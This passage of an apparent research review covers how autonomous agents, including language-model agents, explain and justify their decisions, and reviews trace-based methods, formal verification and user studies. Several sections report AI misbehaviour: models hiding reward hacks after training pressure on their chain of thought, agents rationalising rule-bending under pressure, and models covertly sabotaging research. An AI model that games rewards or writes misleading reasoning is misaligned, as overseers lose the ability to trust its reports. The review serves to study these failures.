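Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who uses software to rank job applicants. He has good but inconclusive reasons for putting one applicant, April, in the top three, but the software ranks her lower. Its ranking may reflect a pattern of people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs, or it may reflect a bias against Black women. If Herbert can't see how the software produced the ranking, he can't tell which explanation is right, and his choice will be arbitrary whether he follows the recommendation or not. Baum and colleagues argue that he then isn't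 directly responsible for the outcome, because he isn't in a position to know what he is doing.

Herbert needs more than a list of factors. In one version of the example, April went to Yale, but her mother bribed the university to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also counts it against April. Herbert agrees that it cancels the degree's value, but he counts the bribe in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. The statement "without the bribe, the software would have recommended her" is consistent with both views, so it doesn't show where they differ. An explanation therefore has to give the role and weight of each reason as well as its content. This is a good argument against purely counterfactual explanations, and it applies equally to argumentation frameworks that record only attacks.

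Such reasons are harder to get from a neural network. Baum and colleagues suggest attributing reasons to a surrogate model, which may be wrong about the particular case. In *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, Speith (2023) instead proposes that the system use an argumentation graph to make its decisions. The explanation can then be based on the graph, because the system used it to make the choice.

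Agents trained by reward have particular trouble giving reasons. One could answer every question about them with "It maximised the reward." Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a reward is a single number, while real options are usually good in some respects and bad in others. They also discuss a version of Pac-Man that learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it learned mix points from the game with penalties for eating ghosts, so the system has no separate representation of a moral standard that a justification could cite. Giving each value its own reward function partly solves this problem.

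Agents may also have to justify refusing an order. In the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, whether the user can insist depends on the reason given. If Ben orders the coffee agent to take the colleague's card and it refuses because of the rule, it should cite both the rule and its purpose, such as keeping a record of who uses the machine. Ben can then contest the refusal and accept liability for breaking the rule. He could not override a refusal made because the task is impossible or would endanger other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. The proposal is a position paper and still has gaps. According to its summary, users can override a refusal made for their own safety, but in its discussion of a robot guide dog that won't lead its owner in front of a car, the owner can't.

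### When norms conflict

Suppose the coffee agent must deliver coffee before a meeting starts, and it will be late unless it takes the nearer card. One argument supports taking the card because of the deadline, and another supports leaving it because of the rule. Each attacks the other, so there are now two preferred sets, one for each argument, and the grounded set is empty. A justification can therefore show that either choice is defensible, but not that it is required.

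van Berkel and Straßer address such conflicts with dialogues about questions of the form "why this duty, despite that one?" A successful answer has four parts:

1. An argument for the first duty, with a reply to every objection.
2. An argument for the second duty that cannot stand together with the first argument.
3. An argument that defeats the one for the second duty, again with a reply to every objection.
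4. A demonstration that the two defences are compatible.

If the colleague asks "why must you leave the card, despite the deadline?", the agent has to say what defeats the deadline, not just repeat the rule.

Ranking the norms, as *prefer* does in AOPL, would resolve the conflict, but the ranking has to depend on the circumstances. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for putting all of an agent's values in one fixed order. Saving the child outweighs the dinner promise, but in other situations the child's welfare might matter less than a promise. Similarly, a trapped colleague is an excellent reason for the coffee agent to break the rule about cards, but a late coffee is a poor one. The justification therefore has to cite the circumstances as well as the ranking.

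Some conflicts arise because one norm governs what to do after another has been violated. Ciabattoni and colleagues take an example from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it does, it must keep the data under an agreement with the customer, and if it doesn't, it must erase them. In the example, the company has processed some data unlawfully. The logic they start from can't explain why the company must erase the data. If they record the breach as a mere fact, the duty to erase doesn't follow. If they record it as settled and unchangeable, the duties to erase and to keep both follow, along with every other obligation. They solve this by labelling each obligation with the fact that triggers it. The duty to erase then holds because of the breach, and the explanation cites the breach and the rule about unlawful processing.

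### Right by accident, or justified afterwards

When its own card happens to be nearer, the nearest-card agent takes it and breaks no rule. The rule "Staff should use their own cards" justifies this choice but played no part in it. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a donor who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is right, but the donor's reason isn't what makes it right.

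A check on behaviour alone can't detect this. The Pinocchio model evaluates actions only by their consequences, so the nearest-card agent would count as compliant under it that day. That is adequate for deciding whether a violation occurred, but it is a poor basis for trusting the agent tomorrow, when somebody may have moved the cards. For that trust, Baum and colleagues look for a system that responds to the relevant facts across a broad range of situations, so that it isn't right by luck. We could test the agent for this by moving the cards.

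An agent might also choose first and look for a justification later. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents under little pressure tend to cite safety rules as the basis of their decisions. As the pressure to finish a task grows, their explanations increasingly present the rules as flexible or the case as exceptional, sometimes even when the action still complies. Such explanations remain fluent but reveal less about how the agent decided. (Reports that don't match an agent's behaviour are a wider problem with language models.)

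A justification may be sound even if the agent made it up afterwards. If the owner did offer the card, and nothing defeats that argument, then taking the card was permitted, regardless of how the agent decided. An auditor can check this from the norms and the facts without access to the program. This helps considerably with neural networks, whose workings are hard to describe.

However, the auditor has to do more than check the arguments the agent presents. An agent that searches for a defence after the fact can mention the offer and omit its withdrawal, so someone other than the agent must look for missing facts and counterarguments, and have enough information to find them.

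The reply also fails for norms that concern the reasons for an act. An employer may reject April for having less relevant experience than other applicants, but not for being Black. The rejection letter could be identical in both cases, and she might really have less experience. To find out whether the employer discriminated against her, the auditor has to know what led to the decision.

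## Language models as agents and as explainers

An auditor who wants to know what led to an agent's decision can't rely on the agent's own justification of it. This is a particular problem with agents built on large language models, which can produce a fluent justification for almost anything.

A language model agent works in a loop. The model reads a prompt containing the user's request and a record of events so far, writes some reasoning, and calls a tool, such as a web search or a calendar. A program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and starts the loop again.

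Suppose somebody rebuilds the coffee agent this way. Its prompt includes an English instruction to try Ann's office, then the kitchen, then the shop, and it has tools for reading Ann's calendar, looking up staff cards and moving around the building. Unlike a BDI program, it has no stored goals or ranking for its code to use. The instruction is only part of the input to a neural network, which may follow it, misread it or respond more strongly to something else in the prompt. The explanation "it preferred the kitchen to the shop" would fit the instruction, but might not be why the agent went to the kitchen.

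The agent's actions are also open-ended. It could message Ann, order a delivery or ask a colleague to bring a cup. In Winikoff's definition, the excluded options come from a tree, and a planner has a fixed list of actions, but nobody can list everything this agent might have done instead. Sufficient reasons don't help much either, because the prompt may run to thousands of words, far more than the tiny networks in the multi-step tests by Bassan and colleagues could accept.

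### The agent's own account

A language model agent's written reasoning often gives a reason for each action, but it is output from the same network that chooses the actions, and training can make it misleading.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, also called reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

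Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

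Even at the start of training, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. The penalty made an existing problem worse.

Anthropic made the same mistake as Google, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Redwood warns that misleading reasoning can hide misbehaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start training them. Redwood also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

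### Reports that point to the record

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues explain a run from its log. Their method has six steps:

1. Convert the log to a standard format that separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. Split the user's goal into requirements that can each be checked separately.
3. At each step of the run, have a language model propose which requirements the agent treats as settled and what evidence it has for them. Every proposal needs a pointer to the log. The agent's next action shows whether it treats a requirement as settled.
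4. Discard proposals whose pointers lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry.
5. Compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label each requirement using a fixed rule.
6. Have a language model put the resulting report into ordinary language without adding anything.

The central condition is that a requirement r can have the status "satisfied" only if its set of supporting references is not empty:

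status(r) = satisfied ⟹ support(r) ≠ ∅

Evidence may be internal, meaning the agent's own notes and the inputs it gave its tools, or external, meaning what the tools returned. This gives eight possible labels:

| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Evidence in the log | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Internal and external | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Internal only | Self grounded |
| Yes | External only | Externally grounded |
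| Yes | None | Ungrounded |
| No | None | Genuine gap |
| No | Internal only | Missed internal evidence |
| No | External only | Missed external evidence |
| No | Internal and external | Missed recognition |

One requirement for the rebuilt coffee agent might be to find out whether Ann is in. If it goes to the kitchen without looking at her calendar or writing anything about her, the label is "ungrounded". If it reads the calendar and then asks a colleague where she is, the label is "missed external evidence". The "self grounded" label is generous, because an agent could receive it just by writing "Ann is out" in its notes, and the method counts this as behaviour that matches the evidence.

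Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 runs from two sets of questions. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that often need tools, and HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. Three types of agent each attempted 116 GAIA questions, and two of them also each attempted 100 from HotpotQA.

For 32 of the runs, a person wrote a reference report directly from the log. The method correctly recovered 82% of the items in these reports on average. A language model asked to fill in the same report in one go recovered 6%, and 74% of its reports scored zero. One wrong detail, such as a misassigned piece of evidence, made the whole item count as wrong. Methods of this kind can recover only what the log contains, and this one did worst, at 64%, on an agent whose public logs contained mostly internal reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools.

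The written summaries showed a similar gap. People rated 97% of the method's summaries positively overall, compared with 31% of those from a model that read the log and explained it directly. They found 73% of the direct explanations reasonably complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the log. Fluency also seems to have raised the ratings given by a language model that served as a second judge. Of the direct explanations that both rated, the language model judge approved 83% and people approved 22%.

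The method lacks the first of the four parts of a formal framework, a model from which we could derive what the agent would do. It has a clear set of questions about what the agent treated as settled at each step and whether the log supported this. The pointer rule is an exact condition that a program can check, but whether the cited text supports the requirement is a matter of interpretation. The method therefore largely provides the last two parts for claims about the run, but not for claims about why the agent made a choice.

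### Explaining a whole run

Chaduvula and colleagues seek to explain an agent's whole trajectory. They propose packaging every explanation in a "Minimal Explanation Packet" with the evidence behind it and signs of its reliability, such as whether replaying the run gives a consistent result.

One study used 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each log and recorded whether the agent had broken any of six constraints, including following the user's intent, choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the state of the task. GPT-5 was not given the outcomes of the runs.

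In the airline tasks, the agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs in which it lost track of the state, compared with 73.5% of the others. These rates are based on small numbers. They correspond to the agent losing track in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. On AssistantBench, the agent chose the wrong tool only in failed runs, but this is weak evidence because just two runs succeeded.

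To use the scoring technique SHAP, they first had to reduce each run to six yes/no labels, one per constraint, that could serve as a classifier's input. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from the labels, and SHAP scored how much each label influenced the prediction. Following the user's intent scored 0.47, keeping track of the state 0.42 and using tools correctly 0.41.

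These scores explain the regression used as a surrogate for the run's outcome, not the agent. They also don't show the direction of the effect. Tool errors scored almost as high as losing track of the state, yet runs with tool errors succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the errors were mostly recoverable and may have come from agents attempting more complicated calls.

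The experiment also leaves open what SHAP would find if someone applied it to the language model's choice at a single step.

This account is less complete as a formal framework than the pointer method. Its questions are reasonably clear, such as which constraint the agent broke and where, but the trajectory records only what the agent did, so we can't derive from it what the agent would have done otherwise. The packet specifies what must accompany an explanation but not when the explanation is correct, and the main check depends on GPT-5's reading of the log.

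### Formal guarantees for these agents

Some work in 2026 gives formal guarantees for agents built on language models, mostly about following procedures or staying within their permissions.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's workflow in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each step has preconditions and postconditions, and Lean verifies that earlier steps establish everything a later one needs. If the coffee agent's workflow includes operating the kitchen machine but has no step for getting a card, the check fails.

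The proof assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that meets the postconditions. A second check tests whether it did so in actual runs. If the agent reports picking up a card but didn't according to the log, this check should identify that step as the failure. The check uses Lean and ordinary programs where possible, and another language model for conditions written only in English. A language model also writes the conditions.

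Wang and colleagues tested workflows with five models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification did 11.94% better on average than those that failed. This result is useful for designing workflows, but it doesn't explain choices within a step. For example, both the kitchen and the shop may satisfy the postcondition of the step "choose where to get coffee". *AgentLTL* (2026) similarly concerns whether an agent's trace follows a required procedure.

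In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a system that checks an agent's stated reasons before the agent can use a tool. The agent must make structured claims about what it intends to do, which rules allow it, how risky it is and whether untrusted documents influenced it. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently. It can then allow the action, send it to a person for review, or deny it, but even a persuasive explanation can never give the agent permission it didn't already have.

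For numerical limits, the check is

actual amount ≤ claimed amount ≤ authorised amount

Suppose the coffee agent has permission to spend 5 at the shop and says it will spend at most 4. A payment of 3 passes this check. If the agent instead says it will spend at most 2 and tries to pay 3, the server denies the payment. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios to test the system against its own rules. It gave the specified result every time and let through none of the 96 serious contradictions.

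The conditions are exact and a program checks them, but they cover only the action and whether it is allowed, so this is closer to justification than to explanation. The agent could truthfully say that it will spend 4 at the shop and has permission to do so, without indicating why it didn't go to the kitchen.

*TRACER* (2026), which is for agents that handle both images and text, has the agent record the evidence for each sentence of its answer as it writes. The paper reports better accuracy than ordinary training on tool use, with total tool calls on the test set falling from 4,949 to 3,486. The recorded evidence makes an answer easier to verify, but a cited source can support a sentence even if the model would have written the same sentence without it.

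### A language model that questions a simulator

Language models can also explain other agents. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present AXIS, in which a language model investigates why a simulated vehicle acted as it did. The model can send the simulator four types of query:

- *add* puts a new vehicle on the road.
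- *remove* takes a vehicle away.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre, such as a turn, from a given time.
- *what* asks what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After each simulation, the model reads the result, drafts an explanation and chooses another query. It stops after ten rounds or when it decides it has enough information, and writes a final explanation. In one scenario, a car changes lanes to the left after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. The model can test whether the obstruction caused the lane change by simulating the scene without the other car, or with the first car staying in its lane.

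The design follows a psychological theory that when people explain an outcome, they favour causes that correlate with it across similar situations they imagine. For example, we explain a crash into a tree by saying that the driver was drunk, because sober drivers on the same road tend not to crash.

Each query that changes the scene alters only one vehicle, which creates the same difficulty as the coffee agent's two cards. If two cars each block a lane, removing either one alone changes nothing, which could lead to the false conclusion that neither mattered. Halpern and Pearl's causal definitions handle such cases, but AXIS relies on the language model to choose and interpret the right tests.

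Gyevnár and colleagues tested five models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Other drivers behaved irrationally in two scenarios, and buildings or traffic hid some vehicles in three. For comparison, each model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations for correctness against an expert's account. It also used them to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table gives the results without AXIS and then with it:

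| Model | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. The explanations written without the simulator therefore helped little, and Llama's made predictions of the next action much worse.

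AXIS improved correctness for all five models, but the comparison favoured it because the results use the best explanation from any round, as graded by the same judge, while the models without the simulator don't appear to have had several attempts. The percentages also fit a set of only 22 questions, in which case a rise from 59% to 73% would mean three more correct answers. No people took part, and a human evaluation might give quite different results, given how leniently a language model judged weak explanations in the study of execution traces.

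AXIS was good at finding causes in the five ordinary scenarios. It mostly failed to explain the irrational drivers, because the models never forced a vehicle to behave irrationally. Although their instructions mentioned that vehicles could be hidden, the models also either missed the causes that involved hidden vehicles or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may propose better tests.

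AXIS precisely describes the agents, their observations and the possible questions, but its condition for a correct explanation depends on a score that someone else must define. It calls an explanation method optimal if the method maximises the expected value of this score, which might measure fidelity, usefulness or what people prefer. If the score measured only preference, the optimal explanation could be the story that the coffee agent went to the kitchen because the coffee is free.

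The simulator also has to predict correctly how the agents would respond to a change. In these tests, it used the same kind of planning software that drove the vehicles. For human drivers on a real road, it would only approximate their behavior, and its counterfactuals could be wrong.

### What the agent did and why

Suppose the rebuilt coffee agent reads Ann's calendar, sees that she is out, finds a card and goes to the kitchen. A report based on the log can cite an entry for each of these steps. But the prompt may mention the kitchen so often that the agent would have gone there anyway, and the log would look the same.

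*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in language-model agents, calls for records of why an agent selected a tool, where the inputs came from and how the result shaped later decisions. A log can show directly that a card number came from the staff register, but it can't show why the agent looked there, only what the model wrote about it. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research says that a model's stated reason often fits several explanations that can't all be true.

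We could test the reason by intervening: run the coffee agent again with a calendar that shows Ann in her office, and see whether it still goes to the kitchen. Researchers at Anthropic do something similar when they study transcripts of models covertly sabotaging AI research. To judge whether a model recognised the harm, they look at what it appeared to believe and what alternatives it had. They also compare the run with similar runs and with runs where something was removed, and they treat the model's written reasoning with caution.

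One rerun proves little, because a language model can act differently on the same prompt. Suppose the coffee agent goes to the kitchen in 95 of 100 runs when the calendar shows Ann out, and in 40 of 100 when it shows her in. Her absence makes the trip more likely. But if the agent goes to the kitchen on a particular day when she is out, it might have gone even if she had been in, and we can't determine from the two frequencies whether it would have.

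## What explanations do for the people who receive them

Even a faithful explanation may be of no use to the person who receives it. Testing whether it helps requires user studies, which are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, only 16 of which included a user study.

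### Four different outcomes

Suppose Ben learns that the coffee agent went to the kitchen because Ann was out and a card was available. He may prefer this explanation to another he has seen. He may feel that he understands the agent, or trust it more. Or he may be able to do something he couldn't do before, such as predict where the agent will go if somebody hides both cards.

An explanation can do well on one of preference, perceived understanding, trust and task performance but poorly on another, yet researchers often treat one as evidence of another. A questionnaire can measure the first three, but measuring performance requires a task with a right answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or pick the change in the situation that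 would make it act differently. They complain that researchers often call an explanation successful because people liked it, without testing whether it served its purpose.

More trust is a good result only if the agent deserves it. If the coffee agent's camera often misses Ann behind her monitor, Ben should trust the agent less once he knows how it decides, and an explanation that reassured him would do harm. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence from many tasks that people who see an AI recommendation with a simple explanation tend to follow it even when it is wrong. An experiment that includes only well-behaved agents can show that trust rose, but not that people got better at judging when to trust.

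### Feeling that you understand

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goals identified | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
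|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the agent about as well from a description of its next action as from a video, but they identified its goal only about half as often from the description. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, but their answers were second most accurate with them. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as people who were very confident in an answer based on the next action were right in 10 of 48 cases.

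The task put explanations of single actions at a disadvantage, because they weren't designed to reveal a long-term goal. Much of the reward forecasts' success also came from one easy case, since only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had forecasts of negative rewards. But neither point explains why people couldn't tell which explanations had helped them.

Explanations can also help people without satisfying them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested pictures of how a game screen would have to change for an agent to act differently. It reports that the pictures helped people work out the agents' strategies, although people were dissatisfied with the pictures. The better understanding didn't help people choose a suitable agent for a given job, so an explanation that helps with one task may not help with another.

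In *ACTER* (2024), 60 people tried to work out which earlier action had led to a crash and how to prevent it. Explanations that gave the alternative action did not help non-experts do this better. Sometimes people both perform better with an explanation and rate it higher. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more questions correctly with the new explanations of how a team of agents would behave, and also rated them higher than the older ones.

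### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff ran the most direct test of formally derived explanations for BDI agents, comparing full explanations with contrastive ones, which keep only the factors that remain after filtering for a given foil. Software generated both kinds from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

The survey drew 161 responses. Winikoff dropped 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. All three groups read three scenarios about a search-and-rescue drone and three about a pancake-making robot.

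People who received contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone more than people who received full explanations. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the robot's scenarios, the contrastive group was also more confident that it had acted correctly. Perceived understanding differed in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance with six tests. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail didn't differ.

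However, neither kind of explanation raised trust above the level in the group that got none. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario side by side and said which they preferred:

| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Preferred |
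|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| 2. It mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3. It flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| 4. The drone, low on charge, flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
| 5. It gave supplies to a rescuer | It was there with the supplies, which were still undelivered | No clear preference |
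| 6. It flew to the depot for supplies | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

People preferred the full explanation in scenarios 3 and 4, the same two in which receiving it lowered confidence. Winikoff notes that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) found a similar split between what people prefer and what works.

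The result for trust needs some caution. Both systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was appropriate, but without a faulty system we can't tell whether contrastive explanations help people judge a system or just make a better impression. The full explanations for the last two drone scenarios also refer to guiding the rescuer, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. This looks like a mistake and may have lowered trust when full explanations were given. Trust also depended partly on people's general trust in technology, with a correlation of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone.

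### Causes and purposes

Nashed and colleagues tested whether people prefer explanations that cite causes that meet an exact definition of a cause. They showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car changing speed or lanes. For each clip, participants ranked seven explanations, four from the causal method and three from earlier methods that use rules of thumb to pick out important factors.

When a type of explanation had both a causal and a rule-of-thumb version, people preferred the causal one. In one example, the rule-of-thumb explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is plainly better, but it also contains more information, so people's preference for it doesn't show that they were responding to the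 definition of cause.

The type of fact mattered as well as the method. Causal explanations based on the current state or on the value of future states ranked highest, and even the rule-of-thumb explanation based on the current state ranked above the causal ones based on rewards or transition probabilities. Choosing explanations by popularity could exclude useful ones, because an explanation based on rewards exposed the probable mistake in the grid robot's objective.

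People also like explanations that mention a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated scenes, drawn from a set of 14. The researchers asked for the car's reasons for acting as it did to reach its goal, for what had influenced it, or for changes to the scene that would make it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations.

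Raters judged explanations by purpose or by influence to be of higher quality than those that described a changed scene. The differences were small, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, and the effects on trust were weaker, at 0.04 each. The best predictor of both quality and trust was how far raters thought an explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. It made no difference whether the writers thought they were explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

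The study counts against answering a why-question with only a counterfactual, such as "if there had been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped". It does not count against contrastive explanations in the usual sense, which name a foil, the alternative that did not happen. The instructions to raters used "contrastive" for descriptions of a changed scene, but the request for purposes came closer to the usual meaning, because it asked why the car took these actions "over different actions".

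It supports using goals and beliefs to explain BDI agents. But the writers had only watched an animation, and no program with stored goals had produced the car's behaviour, so the raters were judging whether a purpose sounded right. They would probably have given a high rating to the story that the coffee agent went to the kitchen because the coffee is free.

### Letting people ask their own questions

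*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search recordings of an agent instead of giving them an explanation. A user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". The program translates them into a formula in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a sequence of steps, and returns clips that satisfy it. The clips match the query exactly, but users have to work out for themselves why the agent behaved as it did.

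Lay people could use the menus. Six questions, each with four options, asked participants to match queries with clips or descriptions. About 90% of the 38 participants analyzed chose the right answer on four of the six questions.

A second experiment tested whether the tool helped people find a fault. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and just above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this and guessed the trigger. Eight then tested their guesses with ASQ-IT, while the other five watched a fixed selection of important moments. An exact final answer scored 3 points, and a partly correct one scored 1.

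The average final score was 1.88 with ASQ-IT and 1.4 with the fixed selection. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger, compared with one of the other five. The ASQ-IT group's initial guesses had averaged 1.0, compared with 2.0 for the other group. The scoring exaggerates the other group's decline, because an early list of guesses could earn 2 points for including the right trigger, but a single final answer could not.

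Thirteen participants are too few for firm conclusions, and one of the researchers sat in on every session. The participants' behavior is more informative than the scores. Three of the five who watched the fixed selection abandoned a correct guess for a vaguer one, and all five complained that they couldn't control what they saw. ASQ-IT users, by contrast, could look for a case that would prove them wrong.

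If Ben searched his log of the coffee agent's trips for days when Ann was out and no card was available, he would find no clips and realize that his rules were untested on such days.

### Is correctness useless, or is something hiding its benefit?

Neither Winikoff's experiment nor the vehicle study can show whether formal correctness helps people, because neither varied it. Winikoff's explanations met an exact definition and did no better than no explanation, but all of them came from the same formal method, and no group received a fluent explanation that was deliberately false. Raters in the vehicle study were satisfied with purposes that nobody had checked. Nashed and colleagues compared methods but measured only preference.

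Correct explanations may help people, but their length or a badly chosen foil may hide the benefit. Length alone is probably not the cause, because people in the vehicle study rated longer explanations more highly, and the causal explanation of the lane change was longer than the alternative. Padding is a more likely cause. In Winikoff's first scenario, the full explanation gives as separate reasons that the robot had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to collect everything it needed.

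The case against the foils is stronger. In the third scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't been thinking of tossing it. The foil in the fourth scenario seems worse, because most people would have wondered why the drone wasn't guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanation instead covers why the drone flew towards the charging station rather than charging, so it leaves out the low battery.

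Buçinca and colleagues tested the choice of foil directly, though with an AI adviser rather than an autonomous agent. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Some got one-sided explanations of the AI's suggestion. Others got contrastive explanations, in which the foil was either a model's prediction of a typical person's answer or a random answer. Another group chose first, and their own choice became the foil.

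When they later worked without help, people who had seen the predicted foil improved more at the task than people who had seen one-sided explanations. They also improved more than those who had seen a random foil, but this difference was only marginally significant. Using people's own choices worked about as well for learning but left them feeling less competent. Contrastive explanations can therefore improve performance, and a relevant foil probably contributes. Winikoff also cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding but did help people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

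Contrastive explanations didn't raise trust above the level seen with no explanation, even in the pancake scenarios where people liked them, so padding and foils don't fully account for the lack of benefit. A simpler reason is that participants already had the relevant facts. The description of the second scenario states that the robot has no mixer, and the explanation then gives this as the reason for mixing by hand. Under the pattern proposed by Fey and colleagues, a listener who can already derive the action needs no explanation. The group without explanations was therefore already informed, and a correct explanation could add little.

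To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to vary the correctness of explanations and measure participants' performance. Participants who don't know where Ann is or whether there is a card could watch the coffee agent go to the kitchen and ask why it didn't go to the shop. One group would get no answer. The others would get a full explanation, a contrastive one that answers their question, or an equally short one that explains why the agent didn't go to Ann's office. Each explanation would have two versions, one true to the agent's rule and one a plausible but false story about price, which makes seven groups.

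Everyone would then predict the agent's choices in new situations. For example, if Ann is out, no card is available, and the agent has money, it goes to the shop, but the explanation based on price might lead someone to predict the kitchen. The explanations must not mention the test situations, because a counterfactual explanation can reveal the answer, as Gyevnar and Towers point out.

If correctness doesn't help, people given true explanations will predict no better than people given price stories, even when the explanation is short and answers their question. If correctness does help but padding or the wrong foil hides the benefit, people given true explanations will predict clearly better in that case, and their advantage will be smaller when the explanation is padded or uses the wrong foil. The groups would have to be large, because Buçinca and colleagues found only a marginal effect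 of the foil with 628 people.

The same experiment could test whether trust is deserved. Half of each group would work with an agent whose camera often misses Ann, and everyone would decide on each trip whether to overrule their agent. Useful explanations would lead people to overrule the faulty agent more often and the sound one less.

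## How rare formal frameworks are

Formal frameworks for explaining agents could be rare in three ways. There may be few of them, researchers in planning, robotics and machine learning may each use their own, or the people who build and study agents may seldom use any. Several published counts are relevant to these claims, but none measures any of them directly.

### Definitions in machine-learning papers

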